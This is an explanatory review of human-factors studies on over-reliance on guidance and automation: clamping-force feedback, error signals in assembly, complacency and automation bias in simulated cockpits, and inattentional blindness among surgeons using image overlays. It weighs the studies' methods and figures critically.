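A guidance system can do little harm to its users' feel for force if they never had one. In *Human Reliability Study in Manual Clamping of Turning Workpieces*, Brade, Albero Rojas and colleagues (2022) tested 23 qualified machine users from Chemnitz University of Technology and a machine-tool maker, who had an average of 17 years of work experience. The participants clamped a part in a chuck, a device with three jaws that holds metal while a machine cuts it. If the chuck grips too weakly, the part can fly out.

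Brade and colleagues asked participants how they would decide on the force. Eleven wanted to go by feel, while ten intended to calculate it or look it up. The researchers then required everyone to apply at least 160 kN. Some participants used an ordinary chuck key, which gives no reading, and the others used an electronic torque wrench.

| | Chuck key | Electronic torque wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Reached 160 kN | 2 of 11 | 9 of 12 |
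| Mean force | 102 kN | 173 kN |
| Lowest and highest | 28 and 176 kN | 143 and 212 kN |

The group sizes come from the text of Brade and colleagues' paper. Their list of individual results has 12 people with the chuck key, so they may have swapped the two group sizes. The difference between the tools is large either way.

The people with the chuck key also judged their own work poorly. The person who reached only 28 kN rated their performance 6 or 7 out of 10. Of the two who met the requirement, one said "not so good" and the other gave a 6. Years of practice had evidently not taught most of them what 160 kN feels like, perhaps because nobody had ever measured their clamping force and told them the result.

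The comparison is somewhat biased against the chuck key. Brade and colleagues had measured how much clamping force a given torque produced on each chuck, so the people with the electronic wrench presumably had a torque to aim for. The chuck-key users were given a force in kilonewtons and had to judge by feel how hard to pull. Four of them normally used an electronic wrench at work. The chuck-key users were also clamping an unfamiliar measuring device, and they knew that no machining would follow. All but one of those recorded pulled harder in a later task with a real workpiece, though the forces still tended to be too low.

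The study also provides little evidence about whether the electronic wrench helps people stop in time, because 160 kN was only a minimum. The highest force reached with the wrench was about a third above that minimum and still counted as a success. An excess of that size could strip the thread of a small screw. The results support using a measuring tool to reach a required force, but they don't show that the tool prevents people from exceeding a limit.

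Before clamping the part with a key or wrench, all 23 participants had to prepare the chuck. Brade and colleagues had planted five faults in it and told participants that an unknown colleague had set it up for another job. The average score was 1.9 out of 5. Seventeen people fully corrected the wrongly placed jaws and 12 noticed a loose screw, but only one spotted a screw of the wrong strength and nobody found the damaged thread. Some explained that at their companies, special staff or checks at fixed intervals took care of this. Because these people checked poorly without guidance, poor checking under guidance does not by itself show that the guidance caused it.

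Attention also matters on real assembly lines. Altinisik, Yildirim and Topcu (2022), in *Evaluation of failure risks for manual tightening operations in automotive assembly lines*, assessed 20 tightening operations. The more critical risks included lapses of concentration, fatigue, insufficient training, frequent changes of task, awkward postures and demanding tightening sequences. The study's risk scores had an 83 to 86 per cent correlation with failures recorded at a Turkish factory. A better signal at the end of the pull would help with only some of these risks.

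### Light, sound and vibration

A system can signal a worker's mistake with light, sound or vibration. Funk (2016), in *Augmented Reality at the Workplace*, compared these signals in a study of 16 students who built small models from toy bricks. A projector showed where each brick went, but the students had to find the right bin out of four by trial and error, so mistakes were certain. After a wrong pick, a glove vibrated, a directional loudspeaker sounded a deep tone, or a red light shone on the bin.

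The students gave vibration 4.9 out of 7, light 4.6 and sound 3.6, but these differences were not statistically significant. The clear result was that students felt the sound exposed their mistakes much more than the other signals did, although the loudspeaker was aimed at the workplace. Of the combinations, vibration with light scored best at 4.5, no better than either alone, and all three together scored worst. Heinz (2018) similarly concludes from earlier studies that a main signal with one supporting signal often works better than three or more signals. Funk measured only what people liked. Some students also complained that the glove reacted late, so the ratings may partly reflect that particular glove.

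Kosch, Kettner and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Tactile, Auditory, and Visual Assembly Error-Feedback for Workers with Cognitive Impairments*, also measured performance. Sixteen workers from a sheltered workshop took part, but four dropped out because they did not want to wear the vibrating glove. The other 12 took an average of 434 seconds with a red light over the whole work surface, 445 with sound and 575 with vibration. Only the difference in time between light and vibration was statistically significant, and error counts did not differ significantly. Some workers never noticed the vibration, which was also the shortest signal (1.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the light). The tone frightened three people. Unlike Funk's students, these workers mostly did not mind others knowing about their errors, since supervisors watched their work anyway.

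Vibration looks better in remote and virtual work. In *A Study on Visual, Auditory, and Haptic Feedback for Assembly Tasks* (Petzold, Zaeh and colleagues, 2004), 48 people assembled a simple clockwork by remote control, and feedback through touch significantly improved their work. In *Evaluating Multimodal Feedback for Assembly Tasks in a Virtual Environment* (Yin, Otis and colleagues, 2019), people used a simulated impact wrench, a power tool that tightens by hammering. They finished sooner when the controller vibrated as well as making a sound, but adding force feedback did not help further. In both studies the device restored a sensation that people get when they do the job directly. A fitter already feels the pull of a real wrench, so the benefit may not carry over to that work.

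Two small experiments in 2024 tested whether pointing out errors helps. In both, participants built a 3D-printed toy truck from projected instructions while a hidden researcher acted as an automatic system. In the Aachen experiment, Markus, Daling and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in time or errors between six people who received error messages and six who did not (*Error Communication in Manual Assembly Through a Projection-Based Assistance System*). The group that received messages rated the system less usable, at 77 out of 100 compared with 88 for the other group.

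Rodríguez-Gasca, Queiroz and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with 12 people in Brasília, reported in *Evaluation of Feedback in Manual Assembly Assistance Systems*. Those with error messages averaged 420 seconds and the others 759, but most of the gap came from two people without messages who gave up after 1,085 and 1,574 seconds. Among those who finished the truck, the averages were 404 seconds with messages and 474 without. Errors were nearly equal, at 3.0 per person with messages and 3.5 without. The messages may help people recover from a mistake, but these results show little sign that they prevent mistakes.

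These experiments bear only indirectly on tightening, because nearly all the errors in them were reversible. Markus and colleagues point out that participants without messages would notice a mistake in one of the next steps, if not sooner. After a worker over-tightens a screw, however, the assembly usually continues without difficulty, and turning the screw back does not restore a stripped thread. A stop signal also has to reach the worker within a fraction of a second, so its delay may matter more than whether it is a light, a sound or a vibration. None of these studies measured how far people pulled past a target. Experiments on learning to produce a set force address more directly how practice with a signal affects later performance without it.

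### Recognising a bolt that is already tight

Industrial controllers can detect a second tightening, which tool makers call a rehit, by comparing torque with angle. Atlas Copco's *Tightening Technique* describes power tools with built-in torque sensors, to which manufacturers can add angle encoders that record how far the fastener turns. A screw that is already tight barely turns before the torque reaches its previous level, whereas a fresh one turns noticeably further as the torque builds up.

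For example, a hard joint might have a target of 5 N·m, with the controller counting degrees from 0.5 N·m. By the ISO figures, a fresh screw should turn about 27 degrees before it reaches the target. If the screw is already tight, the tool might record only two or three degrees, mostly from twist in the tool and socket. If the engineer sets a minimum of 15 degrees, the controller rejects the repeat tightening even though the torque is correct.

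Many systems count completed screws. Without the angle check, a worker who tightens one of five screws twice and forgets another would get a count of five and a signal that the part is finished. The angle check excludes the second pull, so the count stays at four and the worker has a reason to look for the missed screw.

A short angle can have other causes. A thread that binds early may trigger the same alarm, which is useful. A deliberate second pass over a gasket joint may also look like a mistake, because the nut turns only slightly to recover the lost preload. The engineer has to program that pass separately, with its own limits.

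In Toulouse, an angle check could have shown after a repeated pull that the screw was already tight. The software would still have needed tracking to be sure of marking the right screw, because an angle check doesn't identify which one is under the wrench. A powered tool can also cut its motor when the torque rises with almost no rotation, before the screw takes the full load again. A hand wrench with the same sensors can only warn the person pulling it, who still has to react in time.

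## Missed checks in simulated cockpits

When an automatic system in a cockpit fails without alerting the pilots, they find out only if they check. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied such failures on simplified flight simulators, often with students at desktop computers. Much of the evidence for complacency and automation bias comes from these experiments, though researchers disagree about how much of it shows a fault in the operator.

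### An engine monitor that sometimes failed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer an aircraft, manage its fuel and watch over its engine at the same time. They did the steering and fuel management by hand. An automatic monitor normally corrected any engine gauge that went out of range, but sometimes it didn't, and the participant had to notice and step in.

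Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) describe the task in more detail in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, because they had repeated the experiment in Toronto. The task had four engine gauges. If the monitor failed, the participant had ten seconds to correct the gauge. After that, the pointer went back to normal by itself, and nobody told the participant about the miss.

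In both experiments, the monitor corrected either 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of malfunctions. This rate stayed constant for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. In Toronto, each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, so the monitor left two for the participant to catch at the higher rate and seven at the lower rate.

After about 20 minutes, people whose monitor had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, compared with about four fifths for people whose monitor's reliability kept changing. Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, found the same pattern in 24 non-pilots.

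Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent. On this reading, constancy matters as well as quality, because people have a reason to keep looking at a monitor that gets noticeably better and worse, but soon lose interest in one that always behaves the same way. The Toronto results fit this explanation less well, because only the people with the constantly good monitor did worse than everyone else. Those with the constantly poor monitor caught more failures, although it was just as predictable.

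### Why the other tasks mattered

Parasuraman and colleagues also ran the experiment with the engine gauges as the only task. People then caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the monitor was or whether its reliability changed. So a reliable monitor did not by itself make people inattentive, at least in half-hour sessions.

The other tasks could cause many misses by lengthening the time between glances at the gauges. Suppose a person glances at the gauges at regular intervals, and failures come at random moments and stay visible for ten seconds. A glance every ten seconds will catch all of them, every 20 seconds half, and every 30 seconds a third, which is roughly what the constant-reliability group managed. Someone with only the gauges to watch would have to look away for more than ten seconds to miss a failure.

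Those glances also rarely revealed a failure. With the better monitor, a failed gauge needed attention during at most 20 of every 600 seconds, so about 29 out of 30 random glances would have found nothing to do. With the worse monitor, about one in nine would have found something. By contrast, an aircraft drifts visibly off target soon after the person stops attending to steering. A person who puts attention where it has a visible effect will therefore tend to take it from the gauges.

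A fitter with a headset may be in a similar position, because keeping the wrench on the screw takes constant attention and the torque reading is nearly always fine.

### Wrong instructions next to accurate gauges

The engine monitor corrected faults without telling anyone what to do, so its users were supervising it rather than working under guidance. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested an aid that came closer to guidance, announcing each event on the screen and recommending a response. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a serious warning about the design of modern cockpits.

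Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also pressed a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a marker of that colour on a map, and responded when gauges went into a red zone. These events occurred 100 times over eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Half of the students had an automated aid, and the other half used only the map and gauges.

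The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could give faulty information about an event or fail to detect one, and that all the other instruments were always 100 per cent accurate. Afterwards, all of the students recalled that the gauges were accurate, and only three of the 40 described the aid as fully reliable.

The aid gave no prompt for six of the events. For another six, it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted.

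| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |

Only one student avoided every commission error, and nearly a quarter of those with the aid made all six, even though the right answer was on the same screen each time.

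These students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. When Skitka asked them how reliable it had been, they guessed that it had alerted them to 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its instructions had been correct. The true figure was 94 per cent in both cases. People's stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how they use it.

It is also unclear what the students gained by not looking at the gauges. If they had used the spare attention for steering, they should have steered better than the others, but they didn't. They found the experiment just as difficult as the others did and reported the same effort.

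The students with the aid still got more right overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and lost about 6 on the 12 events where the aid failed. Mistakes on those 12 events would cancel the benefit if they were nearly twice as serious as ordinary mistakes, which they could easily be in an aircraft.

The scoring makes this balance somewhat uncertain. On the six events without a prompt, any button press counted as noticing the event, even a wrong one, whereas the 88 ordinary events required the correct response. Some of the unaided group's mistakes on ordinary events may therefore have been wrong button presses, in which case the aid helped people choose a response more than it helped them notice events.

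The participants were also students earning course credit, and nothing bad happened if they were wrong. But experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, and automation bias in both teams and individuals.

### When not checking is the right decision

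Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used NASA's definition of complacency, "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected that experiments like theirs had not shown the assumption to be unjustified. Someone monitoring several displays can't look at all of them all the time. If one display is almost always in order, checking it rarely may be the best plan, even though it means missing a failure now and then. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that the person looked less often.

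Moray later suggested calling people complacent if they check too little, sceptical if they check too much, and eutectic if they check about the right amount. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes a further, moral objection from Moray and Inagaki, who wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the fault may lie in a badly designed system.

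Their point is easy to put into numbers. Let p be the probability that the system is wrong, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of a check. If a check always reveals the error in time to prevent the loss, it pays when

p · L > c

Suppose a fitter paid £30 an hour takes six seconds to compare the green marker with the torque reading, so each check costs 5p. If the marker is wrong for one screw in 2,000 and a bad screw costs £60 to fix later, the expected loss from not checking is £60 ÷ 2,000, or 3p per screw. The check costs more than it saves, so the fitter is right never to look at the reading, even though a bad screw will occasionally get through.

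Now suppose the screw is inside a housing that somebody is about to seal, so that a bad screw costs £600, and nothing else changes. The expected loss is 30p, so the fitter should check every time.

| Situation | Chance that the marker is wrong | Loss | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw easy to reach | 1 in 2,000 | £60 | 3p | 5p | No |
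| Screw in a sealed housing | 1 in 2,000 | £600 | 30p | 5p | Yes |
| Sealed housing, but the check reveals only one error in ten | 1 in 2,000 | £600 | 3p | 5p | No |

The last row accounts for people who look but miss errors. If a check reveals only a share d of the errors, it is worthwhile when p · d · L > c. With a d of 0.1, the fitter's saving is again 3p. Telling such a fitter to check more often would waste time. It would be better to make the check more effective, for example by having the fitter write the value down.

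In practice the fitter doesn't know p. A common rule of thumb is that after n correct markers in a row, the highest plausible error rate is about 3 ÷ n. Leaving the £600 screw unchecked makes sense only if the error rate is below 1 in 12,000, and the fitter would need about 36,000 correct markers in a row to be reasonably confident of that. A month without a mistake feels like stronger evidence than it is. A fitter who has stopped checking collects no evidence, because a marker counts toward n only if somebody has compared it with the torque reading.

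Aerossurance describes a team of British railway workers who drew a conclusion from far less. In May 2015, they had a near miss with a train while walking back from their work site near Doncaster. They had walked back earlier with trains running and nothing had happened, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch too. All of them agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, would rather ask whether people in such a case misjudged the risk or knew the risk and accepted it. If they misjudged it, they had the wrong p in the formula, and correcting their estimate could help. Correcting it would not help if they already had the right p but gave a lot of weight to the time a safer arrangement would have taken.

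The objection carries less weight for Skitka's students. The experimenters had told them that the gauges were always right but the aid was not, and they could check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen. But the experimenters didn't set a penalty for mistakes, so nobody can calculate how often a sensible student should have checked.

### Following people's eyes

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people, who worked through four half-hour sessions while a camera system recorded where they looked. People with the constantly reliable monitor looked at the engine gauges significantly less than the others. This was better evidence than a count of missed failures, but it did not show how often they should have looked.

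Bagheri and Jamieson built a mathematical model of the three tasks. They assumed that a person can look at one display per second, so the looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display can add up to at most 1. Each task has a penalty that falls from 1, if the person never looks at its display, to 0, if the person never looks at anything else. For the gauges, the penalty is the share of failures that the person misses. For the other displays, it is the share of time that the aircraft or the fuel is outside its limits. The researchers estimated how fast each penalty falls by having people look at a display in time with a metronome and recording how well they did. The best strategy minimizes the sum of the three penalties.

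For the reliable monitor, this meant looking at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The intervals were practically the same for the unreliable monitor. Bagheri and Jamieson explain that failures came without warning, so a person had to look just as often to catch two failures as to catch seven.

By this standard, people with the constantly reliable monitor did check too little. Yet Bagheri and Jamieson decided against calling them complacent, because complacency is supposed to grow as people get used to a reliable system, and this problem seemed to fade. Their checking became less efficient over the first three ten-minute blocks and then improved. By the eighth of the twelve blocks, they were monitoring about as well as everyone else.

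The benchmark depends on an assumption that favours frequent checking. The model penalises missing both of two failures as heavily as missing all seven, since only the share missed counts. If every missed failure carried the same penalty, the gauges would matter less with a reliable monitor, and the best strategy would be to look at them less often. Moray and Inagaki had raised this possibility, but the model rules it out from the start. Bagheri and Jamieson chose this weighting because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. The difference might be small in this simulator, where the model left enough time to do nearly perfectly on all three tasks, but it could be large in a real cockpit or on an assembly line, where time is shorter.

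The model doesn't explain why people with the reliable monitor kept catching significantly fewer failures even after they were looking at the gauges about as efficiently as the others. They may have been looking without taking in what they saw, like some of the students Manzey and colleagues studied. Each group had only about six people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

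### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to a shift of attention away from the information that would reveal a failure. This shift is more likely when the automation is very reliable and consistent, when the person is busy with other work, or when the person is more inclined than others to rely on machines.

A person who relies on automation may stop looking at the raw information, as when a fitter no longer reads the torque, or may look at it without thinking enough to notice that it contradicts the automation. This usually has no consequences, because the automation is right. Each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary, so the person checks a little less. When the automation fails, the person makes an omission or commission error. A person who discovers the mistake will probably be more careful for a while.

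This account explains why people caught nearly everything when the gauges were their only task, and why a monitor whose reliability changed kept them alert. It also explains why students follow an aid they consider mediocre, since attention can drift without any change of opinion. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) supports the idea that complacency requires no special attitude. It describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of changing reliability and task complexity. The simulation also reproduces what happens when the automation periodically returns control to the operator, which resembles the remedy Bainbridge proposed.

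The account is hard to refute because people are said to have shifted their attention whether they look less often or look as often as before but miss the failure. A fair test would need a measure of attention that doesn't depend on whether the person caught the failure. One candidate is the time people spend on each reading, which Manzey and colleagues recorded.

It also doesn't settle the argument with Moray and Inagaki. People who check less after many uneventful checks may be fairly close to the best strategy, as long as the system stays as reliable as it was. The habit becomes dangerous when the system gets worse and nobody can tell. Tan and colleagues study automation whose reliability drops silently, so that operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while working. People's judgements lag behind the change. Some lag is unavoidable even for an ideal observer, because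 a few errors could be bad luck. But an ideal observer who knew that systems can deteriorate would keep checking occasionally for that reason alone, unlike a person who has lost the habit.

### Practising with failures

Warnings seem to do little. Skitka's students and those in the space-capsule experiment all knew that their aid could be wrong, and many followed it anyway. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether it helps to let people experience the aid's failures.

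Researchers trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Everyone learned that the aid could fail. During training, half of them encountered wrong diagnoses, while the aid always worked for the rest. Afterwards, the researchers measured checking as in the space-capsule experiment, by the readings people opened before accepting a diagnosis.

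Experiencing failures in training led people to check significantly more of the necessary information, with no change to the aid, but they still did not check everything they needed to. The experiment also did not establish that the training stops people from following wrong advice. Those who followed it had generally checked less than the others, so more checking ought to help, but 24 people are too few to show a modest reduction in an error that only some of them made. Parasuraman and Manzey's review is more pessimistic, concluding that training cannot prevent automation bias.

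The two results are compatible if the training affects how many readings people check more than how carefully they check them. A trainee who has learned to open every reading may still skim them, expecting the aid to be right. To prevent this, training would have to make people commit to a judgment, for instance by stating their own diagnosis before they see the aid's. This takes time on every fault, so it is worth doing only where a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences.

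It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. If people check less the longer they go without seeing a failure, the checking they learned from a few failures in training should gradually decline. A factory could test this by occasionally planting a wrong marker on a practice part and recording whether the fitter objects. Some fitters would see a planted error every week and others only during their first training. After six months, both groups would work on a part where the display marks the wrong screw. The planted errors would have to include missing markers as well as misplaced ones, since a fitter who has learned to question a misplaced marker may still not notice a missing one.

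## Surgeons working with image overlays

A surgeon who operates through an endoscope, a thin camera inserted into the body, sees only the surface of the tissue. An image overlay shows what lies beneath. Someone traces the arteries, nerves or tumour on a scan of the patient, and software draws the outlines over the live video. The outlines have to be aligned with the patient, a step called registration. If the alignment is off by a few millimetres, an outline may sit on the wrong tissue.

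The students in the simulated cockpits made mistakes when their aid gave wrong guidance or none. Surgeons can also miss things that their guidance was not designed to show, even when it is working correctly.

### A screw and a displaced nerve

For *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (2013), Dixon, Daly and colleagues asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target in a cadaver. Seventeen had ordinary video, and the other 15 had the same kind of video with outlines of hidden structures, such as the carotid arteries and the optic nerves. A screw and an optic nerve that draped into the sinus were near the target, but nobody had mentioned either to the participants. Dixon and colleagues classed the nerve as a critical complication.

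| | Ordinary video | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the target | 4.13 mm | 2.10 mm |
| Noticed the nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |

The overlay halved the typical error, but nearly everyone who had it missed both the nerve and the screw. More than half of the people without the overlay also missed the nerve, and more than half missed the screw. All the differences in noticing are statistically significant, but the groups were small, and zero out of 15 is compatible with a true noticing rate of up to about 20 per cent.

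Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of 14 papers, explain that participants then answered four questions, which went from whether they had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual at the first question, so most of the 13 people counted as noticing something needed a prompt. The leading questions probably led few people to claim they had seen things they hadn't, because the overlay group answered the same questions and only one person in it said yes. Nobody asks these questions in a real operation, so surgeons may act on even fewer such findings than these figures suggest.

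Hults and colleagues also criticize the use of two unexpected objects. Anyone who spotted the screw may have started looking for other oddities, in which case the nerve was no longer unexpected. The figures show little sign of this. If seven people noticed the nerve, seven noticed the screw and twelve noticed at least one, then only two noticed both. If noticing one had no effect on noticing the other, about three should have noticed both.

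How much these misses matter depends on how often such problems occur. If, to take an invented figure, a displaced nerve turned up in one operation in 200, the drop in detection from 7 in 17 to none would mean roughly one extra missed nerve in every 490 operations. Aim would be two millimetres better in all of them, which may matter a good deal near a carotid artery.

### How an overlay could hide things

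Dixon and colleagues attribute the misses to inattentional blindness. Their data rule out chance and make carelessness unlikely, since the overlay group aimed better, but they don't establish how the outlines caused the misses. The outlines may have drawn attention to themselves, cluttered the picture or camouflaged the two objects. They may have brought people to the target sooner, leaving less time to look around. Or the participants may have been busy getting used to an unfamiliar display. The 2013 experiment can't exclude any of these explanations, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

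If camouflage were the cause, the overlay group would hardly have had a fair chance to see the objects, but Dixon and colleagues describe both as clearly within view. Researchers could easily check this by showing the same pictures, with the outlines, to people who have no other task and asking them to find the screw. Some laboratory studies of inattentional blindness end with a trial like this.

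*Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in neurosurgery* (Marcus, Pratt and colleagues, 2015) provides evidence that people using image guidance can miss things even when the images don't cover their view. In the study, as Hults and colleagues report it, 50 medical students and junior doctors with no endoscopic experience looked for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inside a model head. A surgical clip was also in view. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip. Another ten had brain scans on a separate screen, which left their view of the model clear, and four of them noticed it. Of the 30 people who used one of three types of overlay, ten noticed it.

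With groups of ten, the drop from nine to four falls just short of statistical significance. If it is real, guidance can make people miss things even when it doesn't change the image they are working from. The participants may have spent part of the time looking at the other screen. They also had less time to find the clip, because every type of guidance shortened the task.

In 2014, Dixon and colleagues published a second experiment, with 50 surgeons and residents experienced in endoscopy. This time everyone had the navigation information, half as an overlay on the video and half on a second monitor. Eight of the 25 people with the overlay noticed the screw, compared with 15 of the 25 with the second monitor. Whether this borderline difference is statistically significant depends on the test used. The nerve stood out less than in the first experiment, and only one person in either group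 noticed it. The overlay did not improve navigation this time, perhaps because both groups had the same information.

Because both groups had guidance, the difference for the screw probably comes from where the guidance appeared. But moving the outlines to another monitor removes clutter and camouflage as well as the pull on attention, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, came closer to separating the effects of attention from those of clutter, though not with surgeons. Participants played a video game based on a military lookout's job and clicked on any threat they saw. Some saw markers that pointed out the common threats, some saw markers that carried no information, and some saw no markers. A rare type of threat never had a marker, and Nicoll measured how often people missed it.

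Useful markers seem to draw attention away from everything unmarked, and clutter does additional harm in some displays. In the second experiment, useful and useless markers both made people miss the rare threat more often, but eye tracking and recordings of brain activity showed that they affected attention differently. When Nicoll repeated the experiment in virtual reality, useful markers did the same harm as before, while people with useless markers did about as well as people with none, which suggests that clutter isn't the whole problem. The boxes that AI draws around suspected polyps during a colonoscopy may similarly draw attention away from unmarked areas.

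In Nicoll's first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and there was only a tendency towards more misses. People who have encountered one unmarked threat know there may be more, which probably protects them somewhat.

Participants may also have missed the displaced nerve for a reason that doesn't apply to the screw. The overlay outlined the optic nerves, so participants may have relied on the outline for the nerve's position and never looked for the nerve itself. That would be closer to automation bias than to inattentional blindness. A study could distinguish the two by leaving the nerve out of the overlay for half the participants.

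### Mental load

Hughes-Hallett (2015), in *The Image-Enhanced Operating Environment in Robot Assisted Laparoscopic Partial Nephrectomy*, showed 73 surgeons and trainees the same 102 seconds of video from an operation to remove part of a kidney. The participants had an average of eight years' postgraduate experience. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture for 40 seconds, and a suture (surgical stitch) appeared in the centre for three seconds. Some participants saw the plain video, while others saw it with the anatomy overlaid as a wireframe or as solid shapes. About half also had to count the movements of two instruments, to approximate the mental load of operating.

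Only 3 of the 39 people who counted noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched. About 90 per cent of each group noticed the suture. The tables in the thesis make clear that the swab figures, 8 and 47 per cent, are the shares of people who noticed it, although the journal version of the study gives them as rates of blindness.

The overlay seemed to make little difference to what people noticed. Of the 49 people who had it, 12 noticed the swab, compared with 7 of the 24 who didn't. For the suture, the figures were 44 of 49 and 22 of 24. The wireframe and the solid shapes also gave similar results when Hughes-Hallett asked about each object directly. Hughes-Hallett concludes that any effect of the overlay is probably small compared with that of mental load.

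The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Hughes-Hallett reports that 5 of the 11 people who had neither an overlay nor a counting task missed the swab, and the results for the other combinations of overlay and task can be worked out by subtraction.

| Noticed the swab | No overlay | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Just watching | 6 of 11 | 10 of 23 |
| Counting | 1 of 13 | 2 of 26 |

Hardly any of the people who counted noticed the swab even without an overlay, so an overlay could not have lowered that number much. Nearly everyone saw the suture, so it was too easy to spot to be a useful test. That leaves the swab results from the 34 people who just watched. Of these, 55 per cent noticed it without the overlay and 43 per cent with it, but the groups are so small that the true drop could be more than 40 percentage points. Dixon and colleagues found a drop of 41 points for the nerve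 and 34 for the screw. The results of the two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Hughes-Hallett chose the sample size to detect an effect of mental load, and it was large enough for that.

Hughes-Hallett suspects that cognitive load also explains the earlier results. People in those experiments had to keep a tracked probe and a reference arc in a camera's line of sight, which takes some concentration for a beginner, while watching a video does not require this. But in Dixon's second experiment, both groups had navigation, and the group with the second monitor still noticed the screw more often.

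Guidance doesn't always raise mental load. Hughes-Hallett's literature review includes a 2011 trial of operations at the base of the skull, in which 12 people rated their effort on the NASA workload questionnaire at 3.67 with guidance and 9.08 without it. A later study of experts found no significant difference. If mental load explained inattention, an overlay that makes the task easier should leave more attention for everything else, but it evidently didn't in Dixon's experiment.

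The type of object may explain more of the disagreement. Surgeons expect to see swabs and sutures in any operation, but not a screw in a sinus. Hughes-Hallett cites a meta-analysis of head-up displays, which show flight data in the pilot's forward view. It found little or no effect on what pilots noticed, except when something entirely unexpected happened during the final approach. Surgical overlays may likewise interfere most with noticing things that surgeons wouldn't think to look for. Researchers could test this by keeping the overlay and operation the same and varying only whether the object is a swab or a screw.

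None of these experiments gave surgeons weeks or months to get used to an overlay, so unfamiliarity with the display remains a possible cause. Greater clinical experience evidently doesn't guarantee that people will notice more. Dixon and colleagues found no difference between surgeons and trainees in either experiment, though they tested too few people to be sure. In another study that Hults and colleagues review, 38 of 46 medical students noticed an anaesthetised patient's head move in a video, but only 13 of 31 anaesthetists did.

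### On the tissue or beside it

A poorly aligned overlay can mislead a surgeon. *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) tested whether better registration, or alignment, would solve most of the problem. It used a simulator, where the software has the exact position of every structure and can align the overlay perfectly. Thirty-six experienced surgeons each removed a virtual gallbladder without guidance as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an overlay, images beside the operating view, or no guidance, and each surgeon did three more operations.

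Surgeons with either type of guidance caused significantly fewer perforations and serious complications than surgeons with none, but those with images at the side caused significantly fewer than those with the overlay. The side-image group also moved their instruments less than both other groups. The overlay group took longest to dissect the area where the surgeon must identify the duct and artery to be cut, and found their guidance more distracting than the side-image group did.

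A real overlay would be less well aligned than this one, so the comparison probably favours overlays. It doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the images at the side were also unregistered, meaning they did not line up with the surgeon's view. Surgeons using them had to work out which part of the image matched which part of the tissue. This extra work may have kept them examining the tissue, whereas a correctly placed outline encourages surgeons to follow it. A fourth group, with a side view that moved in step with the camera, would have helped to separate the effect of position from that of alignment. The trial measured mistakes in the operation, not whether surgeons noticed unexpected objects.

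Guidance shown away from the surgical field can also draw attention away from it. In Stewart and Billinghurst (2016), *A wearable navigation display can improve attentiveness to the surgical field*, people did a guided task on a model thigh bone while small lights on the bone came on at random. They responded faster to the lights with the guidance in lightweight glasses than on a computer monitor, but did the task slightly more slowly and less accurately. A display in front of the eye worked better than one at the edge of vision. Léger (2017), as summarised in *Integrating augmented reality virtual patients into healthcare training*, similarly found that people outlining a brain tumour shifted their attention less often with AR than with a traditional navigation screen.

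These results can be reconciled with Dixon's. Stewart and Billinghurst's participants had to respond to the lights, so they were watching for them. A display close to the line of sight helps people catch events they are waiting for, because they look away less, but it doesn't necessarily help them notice an unexpected screw.

For most steps of an operation, guidance seems better placed close to the surgeon's view but off the tissue. Hughes-Hallett distinguishes finding the anatomy from cutting out the tumour. A surgeon looking for a vessel needs only a rough overview, which an image at the side can give. But cutting around a tumour requires knowing its edge to within a millimetre, which is hard to read off a separate picture. An overlay may be worth its drawbacks for those few minutes of cutting if the surgeon can then switch it off.

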